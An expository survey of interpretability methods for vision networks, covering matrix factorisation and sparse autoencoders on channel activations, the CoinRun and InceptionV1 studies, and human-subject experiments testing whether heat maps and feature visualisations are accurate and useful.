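Non-negative matrix factorisation is a simple way to look for patterns across channels. It begins with a large table *V* of activations from many images, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. The method approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

$$V_{p,c} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} H_{p,r}\,W_{r,c}, \qquad H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

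Each of the *R* rows of *W* is a pattern that specifies how strongly each channel takes part. *H* gives the strength of each pattern at each position. Arranging one column of *H* in the layout of the image gives a new map, so a layer with hundreds of channels can be reduced to, say, eight maps.

In the earlier code for dogs and flowers, the two share channel 2. The method can replace the three maps of that code with two:

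| At this position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Dog map | Flower map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flower | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each new map has one meaning. Since none of the numbers can be negative, patterns cannot cancel each other, which makes them easier to interpret. For the same reason, the method works directly on maps after ReLU but not on maps with negative values.

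The researcher has to choose *R*. If *R* is too small, unrelated things end up in one pattern. If it equals the number of channels, the method can return the original channels. The method is therefore useful for summarising a layer, but not for finding more features than there are channels, as superposition would require. It also doesn't measure relevance, because it groups channels by how they are active, regardless of how the network uses them afterwards.

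### The CoinRun study

A 2020 study of a game-playing network addressed relevance by factorising each activation's effect on the output. In the game, CoinRun, the player must run and jump past buzzsaws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin in a randomly generated level. The network takes one screen of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of its chance of completing the level.

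The researchers gave the network five convolutional layers instead of the usual twelve to make it easier to interpret. They still found readable features mainly in the third layer, which has 32 channels and identifies objects. The other four layers were much harder to interpret.

To measure effects in that layer, they applied integrated gradients, the averaging method described earlier, to its activations instead of to pixels, with all activations at zero as the starting point:

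$$\text{attribution} = \mathbf{a}\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha\,\mathbf{a})\,d\alpha$$

Here **a** contains the layer's activations, *F* computes the estimate from them, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The attributions add up to the difference between this estimate and the estimate with all activations set to zero. The researchers then factorised the attributions, with positive and negative values in separate rows. The resulting patterns matched things like coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. For one screen, the ten largest combinations of position and pattern made up more than 80% of the total attribution.

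The pictures helped explain the network's mistakes. For one step, its estimate rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another moment the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw.

The researchers tested two of the patterns by editing the network. If **v** is the pattern for buzzsaws, the edit removes that direction from every activation vector before the next layer uses it:

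$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

If the label is right, the network should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each network failed, by cause:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
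| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit had almost exactly the predicted effect. The other edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction, so these categories overlap. Neither edit completely stopped the network from detecting its target. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited network did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

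The patterns were also close to single channels, so removing a pattern was nearly the same as deleting a channel. This supports the method for picking out the channels that matter, but it provides little evidence that combinations of channels are needed to find meaning.

The researchers suspected that the features were readable because the network had seen so many different levels. They trained two networks for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged independently, without being told the number of levels, how often eight features from each network were interpretable. Averaged over networks and judges:

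| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

A network that has memorised 100 levels can rely on background details that mean nothing to a viewer. The trend is strong, but the scoring was subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped scoring when the trend seemed clear to them. The researchers consider their explanation highly unproven.

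Even a good feature could respond to different things in different parts of the screen. The game paints the player's speed into two small squares at the top left, and the coin feature also responded to one of these squares when it was white. A bright cell in that corner of the coin map is therefore not evidence of a coin.

### A sparse autoencoder at every position

If a layer stores more features than it has channels, its maps have to be rewritten as a longer list, not a shorter one. A sparse autoencoder does this. It is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of a large set. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common form:

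$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The encoder turns the activation vector **x** into feature strengths **f**, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation **x̂**. The columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the feature directions, which correspond to **d**<sub>k</sub> in the superposition formula. The loss combines the reconstruction error with the absolute-value penalty used in sparse training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without the error term, the encoder could produce sparse labels unrelated to the activations. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the penalty makes the features compete, because a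 feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than its strength adds to the penalty.

The features form a dictionary, as in convolutional sparse coding. But training the autoencoder leaves the image network unchanged, and the encoder computes the code in one step instead of by iterative search.

The same autoencoder processes every position separately, so it amounts to a layer of 1 by 1 filters followed by ReLU. A recent example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), starts from 768 maps of 7 by 7 cells and produces 8,192 maps of the same size:

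1. Take the 768 activations at one of the 49 positions.
2. Encode them as 8,192 feature strengths, most of which should be zero.
3. Repeat this at the other 48 positions.
4. Collect each feature's 49 strengths into a new map.

This raises the number of entries from 37,632 to 401,408. If 32 features are active at each position, only 1,568 of those entries (0.4%) are non-zero, and at least 6,624 of the 8,192 maps are blank. A viewer can skip the blank maps and look at the rest.

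However, all 49 positions still have 32 active features each, including those that show only sky. As with convolutional sparse coding, a zero therefore does not mean that the network ignores that part of the image. The autoencoder also does not make the maps sharper, because its 1 by 1 filters leave each cell's receptive field unchanged.

### Missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had closely studied the network's curve detectors, which are channels that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Some angles had no detector, which was odd for such an orderly set of channels.

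Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in the background, have small activations, so Gorton picked positions with large activations more often to save computing time. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had channels. To test the curve features, Gorton measured their responses to artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some features closely matched the known channels, while others responded to angles that no single channel covered. The network therefore detected those curves only through combinations of channels, which nobody could have found by looking at the maps one by one.

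The autoencoders also split several polysemantic channels. One channel, which earlier researchers could not classify, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex stripe patterns. Another responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

A third channel responded to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into one feature for each angle, plus another that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both angles was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. That feature became weaker and the two single-angle features became stronger, which supports the suspicion. The change also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have shown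 systematically that the features are easier to interpret.

InceptionV1 divides many of its layers into branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first trained on a single branch of each such layer, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. Training on all the branches of a layer together showed that features often spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

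*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined five later layers and trained autoencoders on all branches at once. Instead of the penalty, these autoencoders use a top-k rule that keeps the 32 strongest features at each position. In several layers, animal features drew heavily on the 5 by 5 branch. They ranged from animals facing left or right in the earlier layers to particular kinds of dog in the later ones. Colour features drew heavily on a 1 by 1 branch.

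This tendency is loose. In one layer, the 5 by 5 branch accounted for 40 to 60% of the typical animal feature, and the rest came from elsewhere. Bozoukov, too, gives examples rather than a full survey. Still, both sets of results give a practical reason not to visualise one branch, let alone one channel, in isolation.

### Changing a feature to test its label

A feature that looks meaningful may still have no effect on the output. Stevens and colleagues test for this by changing a feature's strength and letting the network carry on. They compute the part **e** = **x** − **x̂** that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, change the feature strengths from **f** to **f**′, decode them, and add **e** back. The missing part then cancels out:

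$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{e} + W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}'-\mathbf{f})$$

The new vector differs from the original only along the directions of the changed features. If no features are changed, the network's output stays exactly the same, however poor the autoencoder is.

Stevens and colleagues applied this to CLIP and DINOv2, which are vision transformers, not convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has one activation vector per patch, so an autoencoder's features can still form maps. In one test, the network recognised a blue jay in a photograph. When they weakened a feature they had labelled "blue feathers", the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another test, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. The patches previously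 classed as sand were then classed as "earth, ground" or "water", and the classification of the rest of the scene hardly changed.

These demonstrations are convincing, but Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand and rely on selected pictures, so we do not know how often such a test would fail. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) also uses a similar autoencoder on DINOv2, to find traits in photographs of specimens. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied the single vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise an image. They found 90 features in a late layer that each matched a complete group of ImageNet classes, such as whales or warships. These features have no maps because the summary vector has no positions.

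### Aircraft in a convolutional network

Sharma ran similar tests on the convolutional network ConvNeXt after training it to tell apart 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features that seemed interpretable, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None was perfectly clean. The landing-gear feature, for instance, sometimes responded to engines, and its 50 strongest activations all came from Boeing 737s.

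For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and tried two kinds of change. One was to blur the patch, alone or with its eight neighbours. The other was to set the feature to zero inside the network, either in its strongest cell or in all 49 cells. The averages over the eight features were:

| Change | Drop in the score of the correct class | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
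| Patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Patch and neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random patch and neighbours blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Feature set to zero in its strongest cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero in all cells | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero in all cells | 0.000 | 0% |

The features pointed to parts of the image that mattered, but no single feature determined a prediction. Blurring a region disturbs every feature there, and the network may recognise an aircraft from many of them together. Part of the gap between chosen and random patches may arise simply because a random patch can land on the sky. The eight features were also hand-picked from 8,192.

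The figures also suggest that the features' maps were not very sparse. Removing a feature from all cells had about 14 times the effect of removing it from its strongest cell. The network averages each map over all positions immediately after this layer, so the same amount of activation has the same effect in any cell. Each of the other cells can therefore contribute at most as much as the strongest one, so on average the feature must have been active in roughly 14 or more of the 49 cells. Sharma deliberately used images in which the feature was strong. Its map may be blank in most other images, but a sparse feature's map can apparently still be fairly full when the feature does appear.

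### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

One objection to all these maps is that they describe the rebuilt activations, while the network uses the real ones. Sharma's autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance in the activations on new images. Its squared error was therefore 0.22% of that variance, so its typical error was about 5% of the activations' typical deviation from the mean.

A high score is easy to reach with enough active features. An autoencoder could copy 768 channels perfectly with 1,536 features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each channel, but the result would be as dense as the original. The score therefore means little without the number of features active at each position, which Sharma does not report. Even a small error may matter, because small activations can have large effects.

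Adding the error back, as Stevens and colleagues do, answers this objection for experiments on single features. Sharma instead compares each result with a run in which the autoencoder rebuilds the activations without suppressing anything, which separates the feature's effect from the error's. Neither method shows the missing information in the visualisation. An extra map could easily show the size of the error at each position, so that viewers could see where the features describe the network badly.

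### Different dictionaries, different features

More seriously, the features may reflect the autoencoder as much as the network. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for dogs and one for grass, and a dog on grass gives the vector (1, 1). A dictionary with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents this vector with a dog feature and a grass feature, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. A larger dictionary can add the direction (0.71, 0.71), which represents the same vector with a single feature at strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so if dogs often appear on grass, training favours a separate "dog on grass" feature. The dog feature's map would then be dark where a dog is on grass, even though the image network has not changed.

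*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a sparse autoencoder should not be understood as revealing a unique set of features. Olson and colleagues likewise warn that features can be redundant and that the sparsity constraint can cause artefacts.

Training the same autoencoder again from a different random seed can also change the result. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures this for attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output. It takes the graph from one training run, translates its features into those of another run, and measures what share of the original graph the translation reproduces:

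| Translation between seeds | Share of the graph reproduced |
|---|---|
| Each feature paired with a single feature | 0.22 |
| Each feature written as a combination of a few features | 0.57 |

Single features therefore carry over badly, but small groups carry over much better. In a separate comparison, combinations drawn from all the features of the second run reached 0.85, while combinations drawn only from the features selected for its graph reached 0.47. Much of what seemed to be missing was present in the second run but had not been selected.

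This partly answers the objection. Two autoencoders can describe the same activations with different features. A label on one feature can still be correct, and an experiment like the one with the blue jay can test it. But a claim such as "the network has 40 features for dogs" would describe the dictionary rather than the network, and a feature that matters to an argument should reappear with other seeds and dictionary sizes.

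### Features that are nearly always active

Some features of sparse autoencoders are themselves dense, meaning they are active on many inputs. If such a feature is active almost everywhere, its map is again mostly non-zero, which is the problem the autoencoder was meant to solve. Researchers have often suspected that these features are by-products of training and have tried to remove them with extra penalties.

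The most thorough study concerns language models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They took an autoencoder trained on one layer of the model Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training produced dense features, they should have appeared again, but almost none did. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse features, the dense features did appear again. Autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 features gave the same result. Dense features therefore seem to come from the model's activations.

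Many dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, probably because a feature's strength cannot be negative. To represent a quantity that varies around an average, such as brightness in an image, the autoencoder needs one feature for "brighter than average" and another for "darker than average". One of the two will be active at almost every position.

Sun and colleagues found roles for some of the dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is always relevant to predicting the next word. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter. A third group affects how certain the model is about its next word, and removing one pair changed that certainty far more than removing random features.

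Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Most of their interpretation comes from a single model, which is not an image network. But the network Wu trained on galaxies shows that a useful image feature can be active for 99.6% of inputs. If an image network represents something that is present everywhere, such as overall brightness, an accurate map of that feature will be dense. A penalty that set most of the map's values to zero would make it easier to read but less accurate.

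## Tests of whether the pictures are right and useful

Whether a picture of a network is accurate and whether it is easy to read are separate questions. Most of the pictures described so far came with a few selected examples and the researchers' own impressions of them. Fewer studies showed pictures to people who had not made them, or changed the network or its input to check whether a claim based on a picture was true.

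### Clear, faithful and useful

A picture is clear if viewers quickly form a definite idea of what it shows. It is faithful if what it marks matches what the network computes. It is useful if it helps a person predict what the network will do or change the network in a planned way.

These properties don't always go together. A sheet of raw feature maps is faithful to the activations, but few people could predict the network's output from 512 tiles. Maps from guided backpropagation look clear but failed the randomisation test. Printing the network's answer under a photograph would let anyone predict its output, but wouldn't show how the network arrived at it.

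A picture's legibility can be defined, without relying on impressions, as how much it helps people answer a question with a known answer, such as which of two photographs activates a channel more. This is the share of people who answer correctly with the picture minus the share who answer correctly without it. A picture that is legible for one question may be no help with another.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a clear impression was misleading. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each resulting feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heat maps of where it was active in them, and an artificial image made to activate it. In one experiment, participants clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In another, they described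 the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

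A location score of 50 means the click landed where the feature had average strength, and 100 is the maximum. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but those features scored lowest on both location and agreement. The lead in confidence is small, but anyone who had only asked people how well they understood the features would have ranked DINOv2 first.

### Spotting a program that cheats

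Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tested whether heat maps help people without special training to judge game-playing programs. Their heat maps show how much a program's output changes when they blur a small part of the screen. The relevance of position (*i*, *j*) is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here *I* is the screen, *I*′<sub>ij</sub> is the same screen blurred around that position, and π is the program's list of scores for its possible moves. Because the formula squares the differences, the map shows that a region mattered but not which move it favoured.

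For the test, the researchers built programs with a known flaw. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each screen that encoded the move a strong expert program would most likely make. One program learned to copy the expert with these hints available. A control program was trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

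They then showed 31 students videos of both programs playing Breakout, first without heat maps and then with them, and asked which program had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control program (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Program that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The heat maps made a difference of about 23 percentage points on this question, or 7 students. When asked what the cheating program mainly used, 67.7% of the students named the ball after watching the plain videos, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the heat maps.

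This is good evidence that heat maps can reveal such a flaw, but the test favoured them. The flaw was a small patch at the edge of the screen, and heat maps are good at showing places. They would be less help with a program that looked at the ball and misjudged its speed. The same students saw the plain videos first and the heat maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Even with the heat maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the right program.

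### Predicting what activates a channel

People who look at a feature map also need to know what its channel responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people learn this from example images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. They then judged which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

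The examples were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program creates by adjusting pixels until the channel's average activation is as high as possible. Synthetic images are popular because they should contain only what the channel responds to, whereas a photograph of a bird also contains sky and branches. With ten participants, the results were:

- 92% correct with photographs as examples;
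- 82% correct with synthetic images;
- close to 50% with no examples.

Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly, and they were more often very confident. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results and also showed that contrast and repetition help. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. People who had worked with convolutional networks did no better than people who hadn't.

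These high scores come from an easy version of the task, because the two photographs to choose between were from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with nine networks and made it harder for two of them. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, which were channels in the convolutional networks, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

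Accuracy was around 80% for every network when the examples were photographs. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't improve it, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic examples again led to lower accuracy than photographs in every network tested with both.

Accuracy fell sharply when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. With synthetic examples, it dropped close to chance. With photographs as examples, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a channel's effect comes from images outside its top 10%. People who have learned which images activate a channel most therefore can't reliably predict its activation on many of the images that account for most of its effect.

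People can also do better than chance on this task without knowing what the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, from which people should learn almost nothing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. They could use the weakly activating examples to work out what the unit does not respond to. If those examples all show monkeys, the photograph without a monkey is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines of 60.0% and 53.6% leaves gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

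### Changing the game to test a claim

A heat map of a game-playing program often suggests an interpretation, such as "the program aims at the gap in the wall". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers to see how often researchers test such interpretations. In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims about a program's behaviour that used heat maps or attention masks as evidence. All 46 treated bright areas as what the program focused on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experiments. One of the untested claims was Yang's, that the racing program prepared to drive when the sky showed the colours of dawn.

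Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that an experiment can refute it. In their format, a claim links a bright object in the heat map to something the program has learned to recognise, and links that to a specific behaviour. They tested three such claims with a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move objects and change other parts of a scene. Screens edited this way look normal, whereas blurring or masking pixels can produce screens that never occur in play.

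The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Breaking through one column makes a tunnel that lets the ball bounce around above the wall and score many points. The heat map was bright at a tunnel, which fits the popular view that programs learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways in one test and mirrored the whole scene in another. A program that looked for tunnels should have treated the moved tunnel much like the original, but the brightness around it changed considerably, so the heat map had not shown a general response to tunnels. The experiment measured brightness rather than where the program sent the ball, so it refutes the explanation more clearly than it establishes what the program was doing.

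The next claim was that a program playing the maze game Amidar might have been using the displayed score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. The score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the program earned, often because its character died early. The heat map had therefore correctly marked the score as important, but its brightness stayed almost the same whether a change reduced the points earned by a little or a lot. The correlation between the change in points and the change in brightness was at most 0.27, so a viewer could not have used the map to predict the size of the loss.

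The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the heat maps as they come closer, because the program has learned to avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression from watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent link between distance and brightness for the five enemies. When they moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04. Videos of heat maps can mislead in this way because people notice the moments when a nearby enemy brightens and forget the others.

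Three case studies with one type of program show that a reasonable explanation can fail when someone tests it, but they can't show how often heat maps mislead. Interventions can also support an explanation, as when the CoinRun researchers removed the buzzsaw pattern and the network started running into buzzsaws.

### Do selective channels matter more?

Channels that respond to one kind of thing are the easiest to label, and their maps should be blank or faint for most images. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether the network also relies on such channels most. It switched off units, measured the drop in accuracy, and compared that drop with each unit's class selectivity, which is high when the unit responds much more to one class than to the others.

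In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective channels tended to be less important (correlation −0.428). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. There was also no evidence in an ImageNet network that more selective channels are more important.

The result depends partly on how importance is measured. If a channel responds only to dogs, removing it will have little effect on average accuracy over all classes, even if the network needs it to recognise dogs. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some channels mattered a lot for a few classes but little for overall accuracy. To check whether this was specific to individual channels, the researchers also removed random mixtures of channels. Individual channels were more specialised than the mixtures, but only slightly more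 important for overall accuracy.

Switching off one unit can also underestimate its importance if other units carry the same information, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. An experiment by Leavitt and Morcos, described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), avoided this problem by penalising selectivity in the training loss. Networks did not need selective units to work well, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

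Class selectivity and a high share of zeros are different properties. A channel can be blank on most images but respond equally to ten classes when it is active. Still, these experiments give a reason not to treat the most readable channels as a summary of the network.

### Are sparser activations easier to understand?

The ideal experiment would keep the network and the task fixed, vary only the share of zeros, and measure how well people do. Zimmermann and colleagues came close to this for ordinary channels. They computed the share of zeros in each channel's map, averaged over many ImageNet photographs, and compared it with how often people had predicted the channel correctly. The relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The share of photographs for which a channel's whole map was zero did not predict people's accuracy either. The local contrast of the maps, which should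 be high when activity is concentrated in one place, also failed to predict accuracy, with correlations ranging from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks.

This is evidence against the idea that channels with many zeros are easier to understand because they respond to something more specific. It is weaker evidence about how easy the maps themselves are to read, because participants saw only whole photographs and not where a channel was active, so a sharply concentrated map could not help them.

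The result was different in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, whose participants did see where features were active. Colin and colleagues used the Hoyer index over pixels to measure how concentrated each feature's heat maps were. Across the six networks, concentration correlated with the location score (0.91) and with the agreement between descriptions (0.82).

It is worth checking whether the location score itself favours concentrated maps. If *p* is the share of pixels darker than the one a person clicks, and *p*<sub>μ</sub> is the share darker than the map's average value, the score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

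$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to get any value of *p*, so their average score is 0.75 − 0.5*p*<sub>μ</sub>. An evenly spread map might have a *p*<sub>μ</sub> of 0.5, which gives an average of 0.50, while a concentrated map with 90% of its pixels below average gives 0.30. Random clicks therefore score worse on concentrated maps, so the scoring rule can't explain why people did better with the networks that had concentrated maps.

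This result rests on only six networks, which differ in many other ways. DINOv3 was trained to have more local features than DINOv2 and scored 79.6 against 71.0, but the two also use different patch sizes. All six are transformers, so the finding may not hold for convolutional networks.

Few studies directly compare raw channels with features found afterwards. The best one for convolutional networks is *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024). They took 80 channels each from ResNet-50 and VGG16 and used Borowski's task with photographs. For each channel, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of the channel's whole layer. This gave ten patterns, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest in those photographs. Half of the participants saw examples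 for the channels, and the other half saw examples for the patterns. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the study successfully.

The researchers had noticed that people could solve some trials by recognising the kind of object, much like the monkey example above. In two of the three experiments, they therefore chose weakly activating examples that showed the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones:

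| Network | Weakly activating examples | Correct, single channels | Correct, patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | any objects | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | same kinds of object | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | same kinds of object | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The patterns did better than single channels every time, and in ResNet-50 with the stricter examples they cut people's errors by more than a third. People also found patterns from deeper layers easier, while for single channels the link with depth was weak. The network's output was at least as sensitive to the patterns as to the channels, so the patterns were not easier merely because they were irrelevant to the network.

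This is solid evidence for combining channels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The study did not compare the share of zeros in the channels' maps and the patterns' maps. Choosing the most common of ten patterns may also have favoured those with an obvious theme. Each set of patterns came from photographs picked for one channel, so it is unclear whether patterns from the whole layer would do as well. The researchers also think people could still solve some trials by recognising the kind of object.

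Another comparison suggests that zeros are not essential for interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared single units of AlexNet with principal components, the combinations of units along which the activations vary most. The components scored better on interpretability and on how completely they describe the network. Principal components are normally non-zero for almost every input, so something other than sparsity must have helped.

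Studies that use a program instead of people to judge the features mostly reach the same conclusion. This saves human effort but depends on whether the program finds the same things clear as people do. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that some combinations of units scored higher than individual units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small pilot with 100 random units and 100 random sparse autoencoder features. The features had a mean score of 2.90 and a success rate of 74%, compared with 2.24 and 28% for the units. For language models, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives sparse features a score of about 0.6, roughly four times that of single units. The gap is smaller when only the most active features and units are compared one by one, at about 0.7 against less than 0.4.

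A different kind of sparsity limits how many features the final layer uses. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) trained such a layer and showed people five of the features it used for a class, with their weights. These people guessed the network's predictions correctly 63% of the time. This test is closer to what a user needs, which is to know what the network will answer. But the zeros are in the weights, so the feature maps can stay as dense as before.

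### Pictures as a source of ideas

Defenders of these pictures can accept most of this criticism and still use the pictures to find ideas to test, without treating them as proof. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps this way, to explore rather than to explain.

Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man program ignored the ghosts, which are supposed to be dangerous. They then checked the rewards and found that the program lost nothing when a ghost caught it. Mini's team also began by looking, and quickly found the cheese channels in the feature maps. Editing those channels then showed how much of their idea was right.

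A picture that suggests explanations is more useful when those explanations are easy to test. If it suggests ten and two are true, it is useful in a simulated game, where a test may take minutes. It is much less useful for medical scans, because nobody can move a tumour and scan the patient again, and an edited scan may look unlike any real one.

A picture also limits which explanations people think of. If it shows only the strongest activations, people looking at it are unlikely to suspect that a faint activation or a zero matters. Researchers who base their guesses on such pictures can therefore miss explanations of this kind, however carefully they test the ones they think of.

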